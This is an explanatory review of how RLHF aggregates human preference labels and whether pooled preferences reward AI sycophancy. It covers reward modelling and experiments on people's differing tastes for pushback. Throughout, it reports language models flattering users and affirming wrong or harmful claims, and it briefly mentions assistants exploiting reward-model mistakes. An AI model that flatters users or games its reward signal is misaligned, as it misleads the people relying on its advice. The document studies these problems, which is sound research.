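# How Pooled Human Preferences Can Reward Flattery: Differing Tastes for Pushback in AI Training

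## Pushback, validation and how preference labels train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI assistants on people's judgments of which reply is better. A person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. Developers fit a scoring model to many such picks, then train the assistant to write replies that score highly. The method suits qualities like tact, which people recognize more easily than they can specify. But one person may want to be told when they are wrong, while another may want help with what they have already decided, and the usual method merges their picks into one score. Whether that merging rewards flattery depends on several separate steps.

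Take a user who plans to borrow $50,000 and put it into cryptocurrency, a case adapted from a worked example by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. The user has tested the strategy on past prices, has an exit plan, and asks what the assistant thinks. Here are three possible replies:

- **Affirming:** the user has clearly done their homework, and credit unions often have the best loan rates.
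- **Tactful correction:** the exit plan is a good sign, but the loan falls due whatever happens to the coins. How would the user make the payments if the money were gone?
- **Blunt correction:** this is a bad plan. The user could end up owing $50,000 with nothing to show for it, and should not do it.

Sensible people could rank these differently. A rater who thinks the warning matters, and that people stop listening when they feel insulted, puts the tactful correction first. Another rater worries that a worried borrower will hear only the compliment, and prefers the blunt one. A third thinks that an adult who has done the research is entitled to take a risk with their own finances, and finds both corrections presumptuous. (Rater here means anyone whose judgment of replies goes into training, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user.)

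### When agreement is the right answer

Validation is a reply that affirms the user's claim, action or self-image, whether or not the user has earned it. Pushback is a reply that corrects, questions or disagrees with what the user said or did. Both terms are neutral. Sycophancy is validation when the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call it "inappropriate agreement".

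In everyday use, a sycophant is someone who flatters to gain something. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace the term to ancient Athens, where it came to mean people who made false accusations for personal advantage. Researchers who study sycophancy in language models mostly ignore motive and look only at the models' replies.

In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that repeats the 5 is agreeing sycophantically. If the user had said 6, repeating it would have been genuine agreement and the right response. So how often an assistant agrees with people is a poor measure of sycophancy unless someone has checked whether those people were right.

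Most claims are harder to check than a subtraction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore grade a reply in two steps. They first sort the user's claim by how well the evidence supports it. "The Earth orbits the Sun" is valid, "turmeric cures arthritis" is unsupported, "remote work is more productive" is contested, and "my boss yelled at me today" is something no outsider can verify. There are separate labels for partly valid claims, for refuted ones, and for claims of faith or value. Then they place the reply on a seven-step scale:

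| Score | Type of reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strong challenge |
| 1 | Soft challenge |
| 2 | Clarifying questions |
| 3 | Neutral |
| 4 | Omission of a relevant concern |
| 5 | Implicit validation |
| 6 | Explicit validation |

A score of 6 is acceptable when the claim is valid but counts as a failure when the claim has been refuted. The scheme also treats a strong challenge to someone who was right as a failure, and it records the stakes of both errors. If the assistant wrongly endorses the loan, the user may suffer a major financial loss, which counts as a high cost. If it wrongly challenges a sound plan, the user loses some time and perhaps some trust. In other cases the wrongful challenge is the more harmful error, as when pushback talks a patient out of a correct medical decision.

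A reply in the middle of the scale can validate a user's belief without saying "you're right". In one of the paper's examples, a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks how. The sycophantic reply mentions various theories and calls the science complex and still debated. This sounds balanced, but it doesn't correct a claim that scientists overwhelmingly reject.

### Tone and substance

Tone is how a reply is worded, and substance is its content. The tactful and blunt corrections of the loan plan differ mainly in tone, since both warn the user that the plan could leave them in debt with no money to repay it. The affirming reply is about as friendly as the tactful correction but differs in substance.

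Companies that publish rules for their assistants mostly ask them to be kind in tone and honest in substance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for an opinion on a haiku that ignores the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The good answer is warm, suggests an extra sensory detail, and mentions the missing pattern while allowing that modern haiku often do without it. The bad answer is just as warm but never mentions the pattern. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says its model should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". In one of its examples, a pet has died of a preventable illness and the owner asks whether they could have done something differently. The assistant should not necessarily reply that nothing could have been done, but it may point out that hindsight makes things clear that weren't clear at the time, and that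 the grief reflects how much the owner cared.

Researchers can also vary the mixture on purpose. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) wrote instructions for several versions of one assistant. The "objective" version had to disagree respectfully when it saw a problem. The "soft-sycophantic" version had to acknowledge the user's view first and disagree very gently, though it could still point out mistakes. The "hard-sycophantic" version had to side with the user even against the facts.

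The line between tone and substance is not always clear, because a criticism softened far enough is no longer a criticism. Specialists disagree on where that point lies. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise of the user averaged 1.74, while deference conveyed through tone or by avoiding critique averaged 0.21, close to neutral. Praise also differs from agreement, since an assistant can correct a user's subtraction and still call the user brilliant. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), agreement concerns whether the model adopts the user's position, and praise concerns how favorably it judges the position or the person.

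This matters for training because a rater's choice mixes a reaction to the correction with a reaction to its tone. Suppose a rater sees only the affirming reply and the blunt correction, and picks the affirming one. The rater may have disliked the correction, or only its rudeness. The choice would have been more informative if the tactful correction had been one of the two options.

### From a choice to a trained model

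A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then usually train it on example answers so that it follows instructions in a suitable style. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that developers don't stop there because good examples are expensive and, for something like politeness, there is no single correct answer. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

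The next stage collects comparisons. The model writes two replies to a prompt, a rater picks one, and the dataset stores the prompt with the preferred and rejected replies. This record is called a preference label. In author-coupled labeling, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. In the loan case, the would-be borrower would have to choose between being told yes and being told no.

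Some preference labels reflect which answer is factually correct. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks who the president of South Africa is, and the rater prefers the model that answers Cyril Ramaphosa to the one that answers Jacob Zuma. The loan prompt has no such correct answer to check against. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference labels are judgments people make under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, that two reasonable raters may disagree, and that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

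Rankings can also come from sources other than people. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists expert raters, AI feedback and automatic task checks alongside ordinary annotators. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution in training, including to rank responses.

Next comes the reward model, which turns these comparisons into scores. Developers commonly take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer, and attach a part that produces a single number for a prompt and a reply. To fit that number they need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of replies a and b, then

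P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose the tactful correction scores 2 and the affirming reply scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, that a rater will pick the tactful correction. Equal scores would make the probability 50%, and a difference of 3 would raise it to about 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. A high score therefore means only that a reply did well against the alternatives.

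In training, the developers use the formula in reverse, starting from the raters' choices and looking for the scores that make those choices most probable. Each label adds a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the tactful correction scores 1 point higher than the affirming reply, a rater who picks the correction adds 0.31, and a rater who picks the affirming reply adds 1.31. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty. If 73 of 100 raters chose the tactful correction, the total is smallest when the correction scores about 1 point higher.

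Training on most such datasets pools the labels, meaning that it fits one score to the labels of many raters and ignores who gave which label.

In the last stage the assistant writes replies to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for people's judgment, and an assistant that chases its score too hard can end up exploiting its mistakes. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Liu and colleagues write the goal as

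average score − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A small τ lets the assistant change a great deal in pursuit of a higher score, and a large τ keeps it near its earlier behavior. Optimization pressure is the general name for how hard training pushes in the direction of the score. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant from the labels directly.

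Commercial systems are more complicated than this outline. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model and then published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes a mix of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's rules, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal also affects the result.

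### What a label leaves out

A rater who chooses the affirming reply over the blunt correction may believe that cryptocurrency is a good investment and that the user's plan is sound. In that case, the rater considers the affirming reply correct, and the choice is not evidence that the rater likes flattery.

Or the rater may agree that the loan is a mistake and still not want an assistant to volunteer the point. This difference in taste for pushback is clearest when two people hold the same opinion of the plan, but one would like a warning and the other would like the loan rates without a lecture.

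Raters also differ in how strongly they feel. One rater barely cares which reply they get, while another would stop using an assistant that gave replies like the blunt correction. A label that records only which reply a rater preferred gives both preferences the same weight.

Opinion, taste and strength of feeling are all hidden context, because they affect the label but the reward model never sees them. The Bradley–Terry formula can partly represent strength, since the weaker a person's preference, the more their choice should vary over repeated comparisons. But if each rater sees a pair only once, the data can't show this variation. A 73–27 split could come from a hundred people who each lean mildly toward the tactful correction, or from 73 people who would always choose it and 27 who never would. Pooled over that one pair, both groups produce the same score difference of about 1.

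### Four questions

Asking whether pooled preferences reward flattery runs together four questions, and a yes to one of them does not settle the next.

1. **Do tastes for pushback differ?** Disagreement between raters is not enough to show it, since they may only disagree about the facts. If tastes barely vary, pooling them loses little.

2. **Does the pooled score lean toward validation, and where does the lean come from?** If most raters prefer the affirming reply, a score that ranks it first is reporting their preference accurately, and a different way of adding up the labels may change nothing. Pooling itself is at fault only where it creates or enlarges a lean beyond what the raters' own preferences would produce.

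3. **Does training enlarge the lean?** A reward model might favor validation by a hair. How much of that reaches the finished assistant depends on the optimization pressure, on the other reward signals, and on whether the replies that score highest happen to be sycophantic ones.

4. **Do the alternatives do better?** Developers could combine labels by another voting rule, such as the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they beat the others on average. They could also turn to personalization, which adapts replies to a particular user through a personal reward, a stored profile, memory or a setting. Personalization avoids forcing one taste on everybody, but Batzner and colleagues point out that researchers have no clear line between it and sycophancy. An assistant that has learned that the would-be borrower likes affirming replies may well supply one, with no pooling involved.

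## How much people differ in wanting to be challenged

The most direct way to test whether people want different amounts of pushback is to let them try several assistants and pick one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did this with 500 American adults in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. A little over half picked the assistant that affirmed their views, and the rest split between one that stayed neutral and one that argued with them. Most other experiments give each person a single assistant to rate. People in those experiments rate challenging assistants lower on average, but the average doesn't show how many people feel otherwise.

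### Choosing between three assistants

Each participant described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then discussed it with three assistants in turn, for three exchanges each. Participants saw the assistants only as Models A, B and C, and the researchers randomized the labels and the order. All three assistants ran on the same version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the same instructions on tone and format, but they differed in how they treated the participant's views.

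One assistant affirmed those views. Ibrahim and colleagues call it sycophantic, but "validating" is more exact because the assistant affirmed people whether or not they deserved it. The neutral assistant offered several perspectives and took no side. GPT-4o tends to affirm people even without being told to, so the researchers ran the neutral replies through the model again to remove affirming language. For the challenging assistant, they inserted a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out flaws and contradictions.

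The participants then chose the assistant they most wanted to keep talking to, and 273 (54.6%) chose the validating one. The published test statistic fits only one split of the other 227 people, with 125 choosing one of the remaining assistants and 102 choosing the other. So either 25.0% or 20.4% of all participants chose the assistant that challenged them.

Of 500 people, 54.6% chose the validating assistant. The margin of error is about 4.4 points, so the share in the wider population could be anywhere from barely above 50% to 59%. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the share exceeded the one in three expected by chance with three options, not whether it exceeded one half.

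Because a majority chose the validating assistant first, it would beat either rival in a two-way vote. Its margin over the challenging assistant depends on how the people who chose the neutral one rank the other two. The vote would be 54.6 to 45.4 if they all preferred the challenging assistant, and at least 75 to 25 if they all preferred the validating one. Raters who produce preference labels usually face two-way choices like this, so the same tastes can look evenly divided or lopsided depending on which replies the raters see.

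The two groups also gave different reasons for their choices. People who chose the validating assistant were more likely than the others to say their choice understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say their choice was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice.

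These reasons are better evidence of a difference in taste than the split alone, which could also come from disagreement about the facts. People who pick an assistant for its objectivity seem to want something different from the conversation than people who pick one for its understanding.

### Rating one assistant at a time

Naveed and Fain gave each person only one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the objective, the soft-sycophantic, the hard-sycophantic, or a default with no added instructions about personality. They first tested all four without human participants. In one test, the model answered factual questions and a simulated user then kept pressing for a different answer. In another, a second AI model judged whether replies to personal and social questions validated the user.

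Then 200 people, each randomly assigned one version of the assistant, discussed three policy proposals with it: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterward they rated the assistant on five-point scales. The last two columns of the table give each version's rating relative to the default, after statistical adjustment. The figures for the two sycophantic versions come from subtracting one published difference from another.

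| Version | Accuracy after pressure | Replies that validated the user | Respect, compared with default | Satisfaction, compared with default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 50% | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Default | 59.6% | 78% | 0 | 0 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 94% | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 94% | +0.03 | −0.12 |

The objective version was the best at sticking to correct answers but had the lowest ratings. Participants found it less respectful and less satisfying than each of the other three, and they trusted it less than the default (3.73 against 4.26). Its average satisfaction score was still 3.76 out of 5. The versions hardly differed in knowledge. All four got 53% or 54% right on a general test in which no user pressed for an answer.

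The participants never saw the hard-sycophantic version abandon its correct answers, because they discussed policy and its accuracy was tested separately. Naveed and Fain say their results do not show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The policy questions also had no right answer that the assistant should have defended. Someone who gives an assistant a lower rating for arguing against a four-day week may just see no need for the argument.

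The objective version was instructed to stay respectful, but the instructions for the four versions varied warmth and phrasing along with agreement. Naveed and Fain therefore can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or how the assistant expressed it. The three-assistant experiment has less of this problem because its assistants shared the same instructions on tone, although a challenge can still feel colder than a compliment under the same instructions.

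An average also doesn't show how much tastes differ. The satisfaction gap of 0.64 points could mean that everyone liked the objective version slightly less, or that about a third of people would mark it down by two points and the rest wouldn't mind it at all.

### More flattery than the default

The two openly sycophantic versions did not beat the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small advantage, but the estimates in the table don't suggest one, and both versions scored slightly below the default on satisfaction.

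Braden Hall and William Hart found something similar in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), 438 participants each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots: one that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model in its ordinary form. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. The ordinary chatbot had nearly the same effects.

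A likely explanation is that ordinary assistants already validate people a lot. In one of Naveed and Fain's tests, the assistant commented on a piece of work with and without the remark that the user really liked it. Where an AI judge found a difference, the default assistant's comments were more positive after the remark 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the objective version and 90% for the hard-sycophantic one. On that measure, the default could hardly have become more flattering.

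Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 widely used models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models still affirmed the writer's actions 51% of the time.

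Participants may also notice very heavy flattery and stop enjoying it. Neither experiment can distinguish this explanation from the first. Approval fell when an assistant agreed much less than the default, but stayed roughly level when it agreed more. Under either explanation, these ratings don't support the idea that people always want more agreement.

### What people gain from being challenged

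Getting less pushback, as some people prefer, does not always make their work measurably worse. In Naveed and Fain's second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbors. They asked their assigned assistant for feedback at least twice and then revised. People with the objective version, which gave more critical feedback, added 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default and 7 for the soft-sycophantic version. But an AI grader, which did not know who had used which version, found no reliable difference in the quality of the final emails.

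Hall and Hart's participants reported a clearer benefit. According to Lee, those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. Hall and Hart take this as a sign of greater mental effort, but they did not measure whether anyone made a better decision about their relationship. People may also write longer replies in an argument simply because they are defending themselves.

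The experiments by Cheng and colleagues come closest to testing sycophancy in the strict sense, because two of the three used dilemmas in which a Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong. In those two, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in one of four such dilemmas and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

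In all three experiments, affirmation made people more certain that they were in the right, by about 62% and 43% in the two with imagined conflicts and 25% in the one with real conflicts. People also became less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their own behavior, by about 28%, 21% and 10%. The effects were smallest when the conflict was real, perhaps because people already had a settled view of it. But the third experiment also replaced a single written reply with a conversation, which could also explain the difference.

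The same participants rated the affirming replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were more inclined to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports a 13% increase in willingness to return. The experiments measured stated intentions and did not track whether people came back.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the style of the replies, making some warm and humanlike and others neutral and machinelike. Participants still preferred the affirming replies after style was accounted for, so a friendly voice can't explain all of the appeal. Warm and machinelike replies don't differ in the same way as tactful and blunt ones, though, and none of the experiments compared a tactful correction with a blunt one that had the same content, like the two corrections of the loan plan.

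### What people say they want

People answer differently when researchers ask them in general terms what they want from AI. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. In another of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from an adviser close to them than from an AI. Yet most people who tried all three assistants chose the validating one, and the distinctive reason they gave was feeling understood.

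People who say they want the truth but prefer sycophantic replies may be inconsistent, or they may not notice that they aren't getting the truth. Stanford (2026) reported that participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues judged the sycophantic and non-sycophantic assistants objective at the same rate. The sycophantic replies rarely told users outright that they were "right" and instead tended to justify their behavior in neutral, academic-sounding language. A reader who takes this for an impartial assessment can prefer the reply and still value truthfulness above everything else.

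Those participants judged only one assistant. At least some people who had tried three noticed a difference, since those who chose the challenging assistant often praised its objectivity. Seeing alternatives may help people recognize validation. If so, raters who compare two replies side by side can recognize it more easily than an ordinary user who sees one reply and clicks a thumbs-up. But a majority of the people who tried all three assistants still chose the validating one, so a failure to recognize validation can't fully explain the preference for it.

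People's general values can also give way in a particular case. Someone may want a truthful assistant and still, after a fight with their partner, prefer the reply that takes their side. A preference label records that choice, even if the same person would ask for truthfulness in a survey about AI in general.

The question raters are asked may also affect which reply they favor. Hall and Hart's participants enjoyed the validating chatbot more but felt they learned more from the challenging one. A company that asks raters which conversation they liked should therefore expect the validating one to do well, but the order might reverse if it asked which one taught them more. This is a guess, because each participant used only one chatbot and never compared the two.

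### Whether the same person always wants the same thing

The experiments don't establish that the 54.6% are a type of person who likes to hear that they are right, because each participant chose only once, about one problem. Someone who wanted sympathy about a breakup might want hard questions about a business plan.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the choice of assistant depended on the topic and found no reliable effect. The test was fairly weak. Its published details imply 11 groups of topics, or about 45 people per group on average, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. All the topics were also personal situations, so the experiment didn't cover tax returns, computer code or medical symptoms, where people might care more about an error than about feeling understood. And because each person brought a single topic, even a perfect test couldn't have shown whether the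 same person's choice changes with the topic.

Some researchers expect the right amount of agreement to depend on a person's circumstances. MIT IDE, a digital economy research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a project to find the level of sycophancy that suits each user. A nervous new employee might benefit from more encouragement, while an experienced manager might trust an assistant more if it stuck to the facts. The project has not reported results. The example fits tastes that change over time as well as fixed ones, because a nervous new employee may later become an experienced manager.

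How people react to pushback also depends on whom they think it comes from. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and assume that an AI's mind won't change. Participants argued more when they were told that the AI could be persuaded. People who argue less don't necessarily enjoy the challenge more, but one sentence about the assistant changed how they responded to its pushback, which would be surprising if their response came entirely from a fixed trait. Personality measures have also poorly predicted who responds most strongly to validation.

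People's taste for validation may change with use. In interviews for TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits*, people who had leaned heavily on a chatbot during a difficult period said its validation was reassuring at first but later felt hollow or exaggerated. One of them, Luca, toned down the chatbot's personality settings. These are only a few people's accounts. On one measure in a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the opposite happened, and people felt more understood by the validating assistant over time. Three weeks may be too short for the novelty to wear off. It's also possible that most people never tire of validation and that those who do are more likely to talk to journalists.

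Exposure can change preferences in other ways. In experiments with 944 people, each participant talked about a problem with either an AI or a human listener. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that talking to the AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. The experiments were about AI support in general and did not vary pushback. But if one conversation can shift what people want, a taste for pushback measured after months with a validating assistant may partly be a product of that assistant.

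Another gap in the evidence concerns the stakes of the advice. Participants in several of these experiments discussed real problems, but they knew they were in a study and did not have to act on what they were told. Some people outside the laboratory do act on AI advice. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, 449 of whom had used it for mental health or counseling. Of those 449, 17.8% said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on an AI's advice. A person about to resign has more to gain from an honest objection than someone venting about their boss, but does not necessarily want it more, and may want it less if they have already decided.

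Repeating the three-assistant experiment with the same people could show how stable these tastes are. All 500 participants could return a month later with a new problem. If each person had a fixed taste, the 54.6% who chose the validating assistant would all choose it again. At the other extreme, everyone might have the same changeable taste, with a 54.6% chance of wanting validation on any given day. Then only about 30% of participants would choose the validating assistant both times (0.546 × 0.546), and about 40% would choose the same assistant twice, whichever it was. The first-round results would look identical in both cases. But in the second case, an assistant that used a person's first choice to predict their next one would be wrong about 60% of the time.

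## Who the raters are and whether background predicts taste

If people want different amounts of pushback, a pooled score depends on whose labels go into it. Those labels come mainly from workers paid to compare replies, volunteers who vote on public comparison sites, and ordinary users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Choosing raters differently, for example by hiring more older people or more people outside the United States, would correct a lean toward flattery only if people's backgrounds predict how much pushback they want.

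### Where the labels come from

Much of the paid work goes through intermediaries. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe large AI companies that hire vendors, who charge far more than they pay their workers. Outsiders usually can't find out which workers did which tasks, or what they had been looking at beforehand.

Public datasets have better records. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared three in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*: HH ("helpful and harmless"), which Anthropic released in 2022; PRISM, from 2024; and Community Alignment, which they built at Meta.

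| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Links labels to individual raters | No | Yes | Yes |

The 115 HH raters made an average of about 1,470 comparisons each, so a few people with unusual tastes could have had a large influence on the data. The dataset doesn't link labels to raters, so nobody can check whether they did.

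PRISM was an early attempt to record who the raters were. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants first answered questions about their background and preferences, then wrote their own prompts and rated the replies. They earned £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that reuses the data, adds that they were recruited from 75 countries through Prolific, a site for paid research studies. They included British and American samples of 300 that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

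The models in PRISM had to keep their replies under 50 words, partly to limit participants' fatigue. That leaves little room to praise the would-be borrower's exit plan and then explain the problem with the loan payments. PRISM may therefore reveal less about tactful corrections than about short, blunt ones.

For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues hired people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labeling platform. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Raters picked one of four replies at each turn of a conversation. The researchers chose the first prompt in some conversations, but raters always wrote the later prompts, so much of the dataset is author-coupled. At least ten people judged the same replies for each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers separate disagreement between raters from differences between prompts.

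Volunteers are harder to describe. The best-known comparison site is Chatbot Arena, where visitors talk to two models and vote for one. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) object that its voters are anonymous and self-selected. All three work at Prolific, which has a commercial interest in paid samples, but the objection is sound, because nobody can tell how the voters differ from the public without knowing who they are.

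Users who click thumbs-up are also self-selected, and people with strong reactions may click more often than people with mild ones. Without a breakdown of who clicks, we can't tell whether these users like flattery more than other users do.

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that existing datasets mostly represent educated, Western speakers of English, and that a few thousand of them stand in for billions of users. The Community Alignment dataset is a partial exception. But an unrepresentative pool of raters leads to the wrong amount of flattery only if the people it leaves out have different tastes for flattery from those it includes.

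### Differences by country, age and politics

Before building their dataset, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each participant picked one of four replies to each of 20 everyday prompts. The replies differed in the values they expressed. For instance, some leaned toward religion and tradition and others toward secular reasoning, with a balanced reply in between.

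In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced position, but substantial numbers leaned in each direction. Nationality is therefore at best a rough guide to which reply a rater will choose. The survey also measured values rather than a taste for pushback. Someone who wants a reply about grief to mention faith may or may not want an assistant to object to a risky loan.

Petrova and colleagues found clearer differences by age. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, who each talked to two unnamed models at once about a topic of their choice and then picked the better one. They ranked 28 models this way and checked how far each model's rank in one group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A model from the French company Mistral came first among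 Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

These rank differences may make tastes look more varied than they are. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close for the study to separate reliably, so a slight difference in taste could move a model several places. The models also differed in knowledge, response length, style and much else, so the younger participants may have liked Mistral's model for reasons other than how much it agreed with them. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and only 10.5% were for personal advice, where validation matters more. The study did not test gender or education.

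Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used PRISM to estimate the generosity of each of 1,394 raters, meaning the baseline from which they scored replies on a scale of 0 to 100. Of six background traits, only gender reliably predicted generosity, and it explained about 1.8% of the variation. The other five were age, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English.

Experience may matter more than demographics in some areas. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants rated answers by AI models and by human therapists. Age, gender and education did not significantly predict their ratings, but whether they had been in therapy did. People who have worked with a therapist can compare the answers with advice they have received. The sample was limited, and the study did not vary how much the answers challenged the person asking.

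### Whether any trait predicts a taste for pushback

A rater who gives higher scores overall does not necessarily like flattery more. Suppose one rater gives the affirming reply to the loan plan a 6 and the tactful correction a 5, while a stricter rater gives them a 5 and a 4. Both prefer the affirming reply by one point and would produce the same preference label. A background trait therefore predicts taste for pushback only if it predicts the gap between a rater's two scores.

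Cheng and colleagues tested for both kinds of difference in their experiments on sycophantic advice. They measured participants' age, gender, race, attitudes toward AI, use of AI and five standard personality traits. The analysis in their preprint covers 804 people who read about an imagined conflict and 800 who discussed a real one.

Several traits predicted higher ratings. For each extra point on a scale of agreeableness, the tendency to be kind and cooperative, people rated the quality of the reply about 0.15 points higher on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.17 in the second. People with more positive attitudes toward AI also gave higher ratings in both experiments. Men rated replies 0.31 points lower than women when the conflict was imagined, but this difference nearly disappeared when the conflict was real.

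No trait reliably changed how much more people liked the sycophantic replies, whether they rated the quality of the reply, their trust in the model or their willingness to use it again. A few traits passed the usual significance threshold before the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But they tested about twenty traits and categories for each outcome, so on average about one per outcome would pass by luck. The traits that passed also differed between the two experiments.

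This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the tests were imprecise. In the experiment with real conflicts, sycophancy raised willingness to return by 0.61 points on average. The estimated effect was 0.58 points smaller for men than for women, a difference almost as large as the average effect, but 800 people were too few to tell whether it was real or due to chance. Flattery also seemed to raise willingness to return less among more agreeable people, contrary to what one might guess, but this result was not statistically significant after the correction either.

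Some factors did change how strongly sycophancy affected people's judgment of their own behavior. In the published version of the study, Cheng and colleagues report that affirmation made people surer they were in the right if they saw its source as objective. Positive attitudes toward AI had a similar effect in one experiment with imagined conflicts, though the effect was not reliable in the preprint's analysis of real conflicts. Both results concern how much affirmation swayed people, so they don't show that these people liked it more.

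Because each participant saw only one kind of reply, the researchers could not measure how much any one person preferred validation. Two people with the same age, gender and personality scores could have opposite tastes without affecting the results. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed the non-flattering model to be polite but to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some people who dislike such a severe verdict might welcome a milder objection.

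Evidence on culture, confidence and expertise is even thinner. All participants lived in the United States, and Cheng and colleagues caution that their results may not apply where social norms differ. They measured familiarity with AI, but not expertise in the subject under discussion or how sure people were of their position before the reply. Both could plausibly affect how people react to pushback, in either direction. For example, an experienced investor might enjoy defending the cryptocurrency plan against objections or feel insulted by them, and a nervous beginner might take the same objections as a rebuke or be grateful for them.

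In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) call research on AI sycophancy fragmented and propose a theory of what shapes people's reactions to sycophancy. Testing such a theory would require showing each person both sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies on several topics.

### How raters use the scale

Demographic categories also miss differences in how people turn a judgment into a number. One rater may give almost everything between 60 and 80, while another uses the whole scale from 0 to 100. Raj's method, per-rater calibration, estimates these habits by fitting a line for each person:

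rating = slope × reward model's score + baseline + error

The slope describes how widely a rater's scores spread out, and the baseline describes how generous the rater is. Suppose the reward model scores the affirming reply 1 and the tactful correction 2. A rater with a slope of 10 and a baseline of 60 would give them 70 and 80. A rater with a slope of 20 and a baseline of 20 would give them 40 and 60. Both prefer the correction, but if the first rater saw only the affirming reply and the second saw only the correction, a naive average would put the affirming reply ahead by 70 to 60.

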